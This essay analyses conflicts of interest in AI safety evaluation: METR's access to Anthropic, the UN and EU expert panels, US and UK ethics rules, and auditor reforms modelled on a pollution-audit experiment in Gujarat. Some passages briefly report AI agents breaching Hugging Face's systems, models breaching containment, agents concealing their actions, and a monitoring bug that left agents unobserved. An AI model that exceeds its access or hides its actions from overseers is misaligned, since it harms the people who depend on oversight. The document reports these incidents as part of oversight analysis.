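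METR made concessions in return. It contested redactions only when they seemed important enough, and mentioned them in the report only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

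Careful authors drop weak claims, but if METR kept flattering claims that were as weak as the ones it cut, the report would favour the companies even though every remaining sentence was true. An outside reader could check for this only by seeing what METR cut.

The pilot also let a company leave silently at any point before it had approved the release of its private information. Suppose ten developers join such a pilot and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave, the public report covers eight developers and finds serious problems at one of them. Readers would put the rate at 13% when the true rate was 30%, even if the evaluator had written nothing false or biased. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot early, but the rules would have kept a departure from public view.

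Silent exit also removes the evaluator's best protection, which is the embarrassment a company would face for ending access publicly. Anthropic, for example, would be embarrassed to end METR's access in public because it has called on every frontier developer to admit evaluators. A company that can leave quietly avoids that embarrassment, so the evaluator has more reason to keep it happy. METR offered the option because the companies were volunteers and might not have joined without it. Once such evaluations are established, evaluators could insist on announcing every departure.

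### Is METR captured?

An evaluator is captured when it comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Gyges argues that METR was never independent enough to be captured, and that its access is worth little because Anthropic can revoke it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges replies that bank examiners work for the government, and that a bank cannot remove them when it dislikes their findings. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

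Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, since METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. But it doesn't address whether Anthropic will give METR access again afterwards.

The best evidence on the other side is that METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's published reports on the risks from its own models. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small, coarse survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested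 that the model could not do such work.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were harsher in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They accepted that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. They recommended publishing four pieces of information that Anthropic had withheld, and said that what they had read in the private version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public version did.

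Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism on that occasion. But it can't show what the reviewers might have left out of their first draft because they knew Anthropic had a veto.

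A third disagreement, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July. Brinsa describes the gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

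These criticisms were substantive, and an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published them. But in all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. We would expect this agreement from an honest evaluator if the risk really was low, and also from one that was willing to criticise the company's reasoning but reluctant to reject its conclusion.

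A rough calculation shows how far the criticisms should move a reader who is unsure. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that METR is fully independent or that its need for access softens its conclusions. She expects an independent METR to publish criticism like this with probability 0.9, and a softened one to do so with probability 0.6, because mild criticism also protects an evaluator's reputation. After reading the reviews, she should put the chance of independence at

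(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

She has learned a little from these reviews, but someone who thinks a softened METR would almost never have written them would learn much more.

The critics' evidence has a similar limit. Free tokens, investors among the donors and revocable access all give METR reasons to go easy on Anthropic, but they don't show that it has done so. METR's own account of the claims it left out comes closer to showing an effect, but METR is the only source for it and describes those claims as marginal.

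The state of the science makes the dispute harder to resolve. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety implies more than anyone can currently do. She notes that developers don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A financial auditor who approves false accounts may eventually face a bankruptcy and a court, but an AI evaluator who rates a risk "low" when "moderate" would have been fairer may never face anything comparable.

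A second evaluator with the same access would provide a better test, especially if it had different donors and did not expect to work with Anthropic again. If it read the same private evidence and reached the same conclusions as METR, there would be less reason to worry about softening. A model that METR considered too dangerous to release would be more revealing, because METR would have to risk its access to report that conclusion.

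## Government and international expert panels

METR has to stay on good terms with Anthropic to keep its access. A government body can be in a stronger position, because the law may oblige a developer to answer its questions. But governments recruit experts from the same small field, and many of those experts have worked for developers or depended on them for funding. The European Union bars developers' current employees from its expert panel and publishes the members' other ties. The United Nations panel includes developers' employees, and it published its first report without any declarations of members' interests. Britain and the United States mostly handle conflicts case by case.

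### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence and, according to the UN, presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their employers. Secretary-General António Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. The founding resolution allows at most two members with the same affiliation.

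Some members of the UN's independent panel on AI currently work for AI developers. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Both serve in a personal capacity, but their employers still pay their salaries. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so a finding against OpenAI could hurt Tadesse's employer and help Barral's.

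The panel began without detailed rules on conflicts of interest. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that governments could not agree on a full set of principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

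Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first report. The report names the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Members may have told the UN about their ties privately, but readers can't correct for ties they don't know about. Other bodies publish or check more. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

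In September 2026, the news outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel's links to donors, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". This acknowledgment does not necessarily mean that the UN doubted the panel's findings.

Public records confirm at least one tie of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that launched in 2025 with money from Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, among others. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were early investors in Anthropic. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio's post at LawZero but not LawZero's donors. Two months before the Byline Times investigation, Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing information was not evidence of capture and that they did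 not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members.

The panel has criticized OpenAI. Its first thematic brief, published four days before Ahmed's article, examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's view that OpenAI's case showed neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI's investors would be very unlikely to choose this subject.

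But donors could also influence a UN panel in the opposite direction, because people who fund research on AI catastrophes may want it to emphasise catastrophic risk. Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report gives much more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research of some prominent members. Those members may be right about which risks matter most, but without an account of how the panel chose its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

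This report presents a broad consensus, with the caveat that "no member endorses every point", so even if every member fully declared their ties, a reader couldn't tell who had shaped which conclusion. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish competing views where members disagree, and to set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. Their article discloses that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

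Ties to governments can also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

### The EU panel

The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that helps enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, throughout their two-year term, from being employees of an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant interests of close family members, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The European Commission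 publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asks about much more than current jobs. Applicants had to list the following:

- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the past five years with any organisation that has an interest in the panel's field
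- research support in the past five years, including support to the institution they belong to
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one such company, or a stake that carries at least 5% of its votes
- relevant interests of a spouse, child or parent
- anything else that others could see as undermining their independence.

The form would reveal a past job that AEF-1's employment question does not cover, but it would reveal a sister's shares only if the applicant listed them under the last question. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, also checks public information such as applicants' publications, whereas the FDA relies on what its committee members report.

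A declared tie does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If officials decide that it creates a conflict of interest, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as a bar on drafting certain opinions, voting on them or joining certain discussions. The EU uses an outright ban for current jobs, and disclosure followed by possible recusal for most other ties.

The European Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. It says most members are academics, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission's page links to a document with the members' biographies and declarations of interests. Bengio sits on both this panel and the UN's, so the EU publishes a declaration from him, while the UN panel's preliminary report contained none.

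The ban leaves out some of the ties that panel members have to developers. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. He would have to declare this, but it doesn't bar him. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations. The ban covers an expert's own contract with a developer, but it isn't clear that it covers a developer's contract with the expert's organisation. The panel also needs Hobbhahn's experience of testing frontier models. The Commission could keep him on the panel but assign other members to tasks that concern Apollo's customers.

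Assignments to individual tasks matter more than the full panel's votes. For each task, the Commission can appoint a lead author and two contributors, after considering possible conflicts. A member with ties to a developer has one of 60 votes on the panel but would be one of three people on a task team. If the team needs a developer's confidential information, the AI Office gives access only to those three, so the other 57 members can't check how they used it. Screening the three carefully would therefore do more good than screening every member equally.

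Recusal can make it harder for the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert needs the agreement of a majority of the panel's 60 members, or 31 votes. If 15 members stepped aside because of ties to the developer, the alert would still need 31 votes, or 69% of the remaining 45, a problem that could also arise on the invented panel of seven. The panel's rules of procedure may also provide for a silence procedure, in which a member who doesn't object counts as agreeing. Recusal under that procedure could make an alert easier to pass, unless the rules say how to count members who step aside.

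The panel's best-known contribution so far has been helping the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members supplied some of the Office's questions. The companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached containment, and for what they had changed since. The Office decides whether to send such a request, so a member with a tie to a company can't block one alone. But that member could weaken the request by not proposing an awkward question, and nobody would notice the omission.

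The Commission applies a looser standard to some other advisers. In June 2026 it appointed a special adviser on industrial AI who has a current role at Siemens, which some lawmakers accuse of trying to weaken the AI Act. Newswav's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* reports that the Commission saw no conflict of interest. Its spokesman said the adviser was there "for the other side", meaning innovation rather than regulation. That might justify hearing from him, but he could still favour Siemens over other companies that want to innovate.

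### Britain: selling before starting

Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. He was a technology investor who had backed dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic. The taskforce would study the most capable models, so recusal would have kept him out of much of its work. Instead, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

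The sale removed Hogarth's most direct financial tie without losing his knowledge of the industry. But it covered only part of his interest in AI, because he continued to work with Plural, the venture capital firm he had co-founded. Many start-ups depend on foundation models without building them, so a strict rule on models could still affect the value of these companies.

The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. Its civil servants are subject to the general rules of the Civil Service Management Code. They must declare any shares or business interests, their own or their immediate family's, that they could use their official position to further. The department can then tell them whether to keep or sell a holding and how to manage it. They also need permission for outside work that might affect their job, and the rules on leaving the civil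 service can restrict the work they take afterward for up to two years.

These rules give managers more options than a ban would, but also leave more to their judgement. Suppose Hanna joined the institute with her $200,000 of shares. One manager might tell her to sell before she tested anything, while another might only keep her off that developer's models. Outsiders would find it hard to compare the two decisions, because the general rules don't require the department to publish ordinary staff's declarations.

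Many of the scientists whom governments most want to hire have worked for AI developers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that Britain hired a former DeepMind researcher and the United States a former OpenAI researcher to advise on AI safety. It adds that suitable candidates could earn six- or seven-figure salaries at a leading developer. The gap in pay makes these people hard to recruit and may tempt them to return to industry.

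### The American statute and its waivers

The American recusal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal officials from taking part in any "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of their spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer. Officials who violate it can be imprisoned.

A particular matter can involve named parties, such as a contract with one developer, or be a "matter of general applicability", such as a regulation that affects all developers but not the whole economy. Very broad policy, such as a plan for education and research across many industries, may fall outside the statute. An adviser on AI who owns shares in developers could therefore discuss national science policy, but would need to sell the shares or get a waiver before helping to write a rule on frontier models.

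To grant an ordinary waiver, the official who appointed the adviser must find, in advance and in writing, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the adviser's work. An easier test applies to members of advisory committees, who can receive a waiver even for a large interest if they are useful enough.

President Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist, White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks kept his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, Weiss (2025) reports that Sacks and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. He also sold investments in Amazon, Meta and xAI, according to The Public's Radio.

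He and Craft also kept many investments, including more than 400 in technology companies with links to AI, according to The Public's Radio. Newsio's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings* (2025) adds that Craft stayed invested in some funds that held digital assets. Stakes in private start-ups can be hard to sell, and a venture fund's holdings belong partly to its outside investors, so Sacks could not have sold everything in a week. But he could have given up his own share of the funds' profits or taken a narrower job.

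Instead, the White House gave Sacks two waivers, as Loizos (2025) describes in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. The March 2025 waiver, as quoted by The Lever, covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". It lets him work on rules for the whole industry, but on its face it doesn't cover a contract or investigation involving one company. The second waiver dealt with his AI interests.

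The White House issued the March waiver under the clause requiring a finding that the remaining interest is not substantial. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators objected that the public could not verify the facts behind this finding because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told The Public's Radio that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis.

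Whether officials find an interest small can depend on how they measure it. Suppose an adviser worth $1 billion holds stakes of $50,000 in each of 400 AI start-ups. Together the stakes make up only 2% of the adviser's wealth, but they are worth $20 million, and a single rule that raised the value of AI start-ups by 10% would earn the adviser $2 million. An official who looked at each stake separately would miss this. Considering a person's total wealth makes some sense, since $2 million matters less to a billionaire than to most people, but a public waiver should at least give both the total value of the stakes and their share of the adviser's wealth.

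The person who grants a waiver may also have a reason to be generous. David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed the March waiver for Sacks, whom the president had already chosen as an adviser. The Lever reports that Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. FDA staff also grant waivers to members the agency wants at a meeting, but each waiver covers a single meeting, whereas Sacks's waivers covered whole industries.

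Sacks was also a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. The Office of Senator Warren points out that these employees have more flexible ethics rules because their work is meant to be temporary, and that private companies may pay them for time they spend on government work. AI Directory reports that Sacks is no longer a special government employee and has left the formal role that went with that status.

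Sacks reduced his incentive by selling his largest holdings, and the waivers disclosed some of what he kept, but neither limited how much companies could benefit from his position. Loizos reports that when the AI start-up Vultron announced a $22 million funding round in July 2025, it highlighted its backing from a firm "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". That link could attract customers and investors even if Sacks never did anything for the company.

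### The rules by type of tie

| Body | Equity | Grant | Current job at a developer | Past job at a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | No published limit | No published limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU panel | Declare above €10,000 or 5% of votes; restrictions possible | Declare if within five years | Barred | Declare if within five years |
| UK AI Security Institute staff | Declare if official work could advance it; the department may order a sale | General duty to avoid conflicts | Needs permission | General duty to avoid conflicts |
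| US officials, under section 208 | Step aside, sell or get a waiver | Counts if it creates a current financial interest | The employer's interests count as the official's own | Not covered, unless a financial interest remains |

The EU has the clearest rule on current jobs, but British and American officials can face stronger measures over shares. An EU panel member might keep €9,000 of a developer's shares without having to list them under investments.

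### Members or witnesses

People who want industry experts on these panels argue that outsiders would miss too much. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, says that many of the best experts have research grants from industry or have done testing or policy work for it. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, thinks this is acceptable if enough panel members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He also criticises the EU's national quotas, which reserve at least 48 of the 60 seats for citizens of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If experts are scarce, the quotas may shrink the pool of candidates as much as a strict conflict-of-interest rule would.

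Impartiality as a group is hard to achieve. Members with ties to rival developers might balance each other on a question about one company, but they could all prefer weak rules for the industry. Balance across the full panel also does little to keep the advice impartial when only three people write it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties took the opposite view in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them, and argued that Europe funds enough excellent academics to fill the seats. It also warned that AI developers could copy a drug company that had recently won a case against an EU decision by challenging the impartiality of the experts behind it. A developer might defeat a decision by pointing to an expert's ties to a competitor.

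artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* summarizes the AI Act as requiring the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, so the law doesn't require every tie to be removed. The Commission found 60 experts who met its ban on current jobs and contracts, which suggests the ban is practical. This doesn't show that 60 equally good experts without any past jobs or grants were available.

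ICCL suggested that experts with conflicts could join the separate Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society groups advise the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the forum and the scientific panel together. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the forum has since elected one co-chair from a Portuguese AI company and another from a civil liberties group. The scientific panel can question companies at hearings and must publish who took part and what it concluded.

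The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a similar arrangement for the UN. Under its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the main expert committee would have no direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council would give industry's views. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. A developer's engineer could then help explain how a model works while others decided what to tell governments. The cap would protect a group of 20 much better than a group of five, where three people would be a majority.

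Witnesses answer the questions that members think of, so a panel that hears an engineer as a witness instead of appointing them loses a member who could point out that it has asked the wrong question. The panel could reduce this loss by inviting the engineer to comment in writing on its list of questions before the hearing, and publishing the comments.

Even a panel without industry members may depend on industry evidence. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel's preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers and people close to them. The United Nations University (UNU, 2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. The UN panel could start by marking which findings rely on developers' own figures.

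### A standards body run by developers

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning their own body, which would set safety standards without government oversight, and that they hope to launch it by early 2027. The article's tags include the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The body's independence will depend on who appoints its board, who pays for it and whether developers' employees vote on the standards. If each company had a seat, a representative could leave the room during a complaint about their own company, but recusal would not work for a vote on how much testing to require before a release, because all three companies would have to spend time and money on stricter testing. People without ties to any developer could set the standard, and the developers' engineers could still explain what a test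 involves, as witnesses do at the EU panel's hearings.

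## Remedies that change who pays, who chooses and who holds shares

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can reward a mild report with more work. Disclosing the payment leaves that incentive in place, and the evaluator can hardly recuse itself from evaluating its own customer. Under stronger remedies, someone else picks the evaluator, the money comes from a shared pool, or the people involved sell their shares and wait before changing jobs. The strongest field test of such a change comes from pollution auditing in India.

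### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke. On paper, the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit and strike off an auditor who filed a false one.

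In practice, plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that seemed to need these audits. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

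- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report concluded.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

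Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average also depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were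 genuine.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the new system got the same package, so the experiment measured the effect of the whole package but not how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. Central payment would do little if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment would leave room for bribes if nobody checked the readings, and auditors might skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

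Auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, when accuracy did not affect their pay, so the bonuses can't explain the whole improvement. When the bonuses began, the auditors' reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants. This suggests the bonuses helped too, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started, and something else may have changed that year.

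Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it, so the new system did not merely attract more honest firms.

### From boilers to AI models

Many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently making up figures. Deliberate fraud like this should be easier to deter than bias an evaluator hasn't noticed. But changing who hires the evaluator may help with unnoticed bias too, since the Big Four auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment were more lenient towards a company when told that it had hired them. An evaluator who works for a fund has less reason to see the developer as a client.

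The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI oversight. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later, and a second team can rerun a test of whether a model breaks into a network. But nobody can repeat a measurement of the chance that the model will escape human control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

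An example shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per review and expects nine more reviews from each of five developers, worth $22.5 million in total. A harsh report would cost it $2.5 million of that work, as in the earlier example. If it softens the report, there is a 20% chance of a repeat check, and being caught would end all its work. When checks always detect softening, the average penalty is

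0.20 × $22.5 million = $4.5 million,

so softening doesn't pay. When checks detect it only half the time, the average penalty falls to $2.25 million, and softening pays again. Random assignment attacks the problem from the other side, because a mild report no longer brings the evaluator more work.

Good records would make repeat checks more useful. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier developers, needs both records made at the time and truly independent verification. If an evaluator logs each test as it runs, a second team can check whether the first one stopped testing too soon.

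### Selling the shares

Divestment addresses the shares that evaluators' staff already own, which a fund that pays evaluators does not. The best evidence for divestment comes from Sah and Loewenstein's laboratory experiments, where advice became much more accurate when many advisers turned down the conflicted pay. Divestment has limits, since agents paid a flat fee in the company valuation experiments still favoured their own side.

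Selling can be expensive. If Hanna paid $50,000 for shares now worth $200,000 and owes 20% tax on the gain, selling means an immediate tax bill of $30,000. American law lets federal employees who have to sell postpone this tax if they reinvest in assets such as government bonds or diversified funds. Staff at private evaluators get no such relief, though their employer could cover part of the cost. Hanna would also give up any further rise in the price, which may be the bigger loss for someone who expects AI to succeed.

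Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who come from AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. This should become less of a problem as developers list their shares, which Anthropic plans to do. Shares in unlisted companies can sometimes be sold too. Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his stakes in private AI companies when he took over Britain's taskforce.

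### Waiting between jobs

An evaluator who has sold their shares can still hope for a job with the developer. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They base their case on existing rules in nuclear power, banking and auditing and on the incentives involved, not on measurements of how much more honest such rules make people. In the earlier example, a one-year wait removed only a quarter of Hanna's incentive to soften her report.

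When someone goes to work for a company they oversaw, American banking rules restrict that person, while auditing rules restrict their former employer, a difference that matters for AI. A senior bank examiner has to wait a year before working for a bank she examined. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

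Copying the auditing rule would be risky while there are so few evaluators. A developer that no longer wanted METR to evaluate it could disqualify METR for a year by hiring one of its staff into a senior job. A large company can usually find another accounting firm, but no other evaluator yet has METR's level of access at Anthropic. The rule for bank examiners avoids this problem because it restricts only the person who moves.

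Evaluators may also struggle to impose a waiting period by contract. California, where many developers and evaluators are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. A promise between a developer and an evaluator not to hire each other's staff could violate competition law. Legislation could settle both questions, but it would not solve the hiring problem, since Charnock and colleagues expect that limits on later careers would make evaluators harder to recruit.

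### Rotating evaluators

An evaluator who works with the same company for years may become attached to it and come to rely on its business. Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing an AI company's assessor after a set period, much as the United Kingdom requires listed companies to change auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened audit rules, left it out.

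Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone isn't enough. The old system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one, so a firm with a reputation for leniency would still find work. Rotation protects an evaluator's independence better if the developer can't end the contract early or choose the replacement.

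Rotating embedded teams also takes time, because each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. If that takes six weeks, a team that is replaced every six months spends about 23% of its posting learning, compared with about 6% for a team replaced every two years. Longer postings are more efficient, but they give friendships with the developer's staff more time to form.

Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded at the developer review the findings from time to time. These reviewers would have fewer friends at the developer, but they would work for the same organisation as the embedded evaluators, so they would have the same reason to protect its access to the developer.

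### Separating advice from inspection

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from selling it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie describe how Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

The ban removes one reason for auditors to please the client, but the client still pays the audit fee. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. The auditors in the Big Four experiment leaned towards a company that had hired them even without a consulting contract.

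AI evaluators face a version of the same problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later tests them, so that a harsh verdict would be a criticism of the firm's own work. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic raises a related worry, although Accenture's evaluators may not have designed the controls they test.

A strict ban could prevent useful help, such as explaining how a flaw works. When METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, it found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. A sensible rule would let an evaluator explain a flaw in full, but require a different evaluator to test the repair if the first one designed it.

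### Limiting the share of tied members

A board or panel can cap the number of members with ties instead of excluding them all. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a five-member board to oversee auditors and required that exactly two members be current or former certified public accountants. The board could draw on the profession's knowledge without giving the profession a majority.

A cap limits bias without removing it. On the invented panel of seven, with the same voting probabilities as before (0.4 for untied members and 0.8 for tied ones), the chance of approval depends on the number of tied members:

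| Tied members on the panel | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| One | 40% |
| Two | 53% |
| Three | 66% |

Each extra tied member raises the chance of approval by 11 to 13 percentage points, so no number is clearly safe. A cap of three would prevent tied members from winning a vote on their own, but three tied members would still more than double the chance of approval. The calculation also leaves out persuasion, which could make even one tied member much more influential. But if tied members know things that the others don't, some of the extra approvals may be correct. The FDA's committees lost expertise when Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers.

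### Four proposals for AI

Some recent rules for AI repeat the basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Illinois law on yearly audits requires large developers to retain the auditor themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

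Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, argues that credible rules protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Gujarat's prices support this, because an honest firm that charged enough to cover the cost of its measurements would have had trouble competing with one that skipped them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat system. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the work. A developer could no longer reward a particular auditor with more business, but it could decline to join, and the clearinghouse would lose some of its income if a large developer left.

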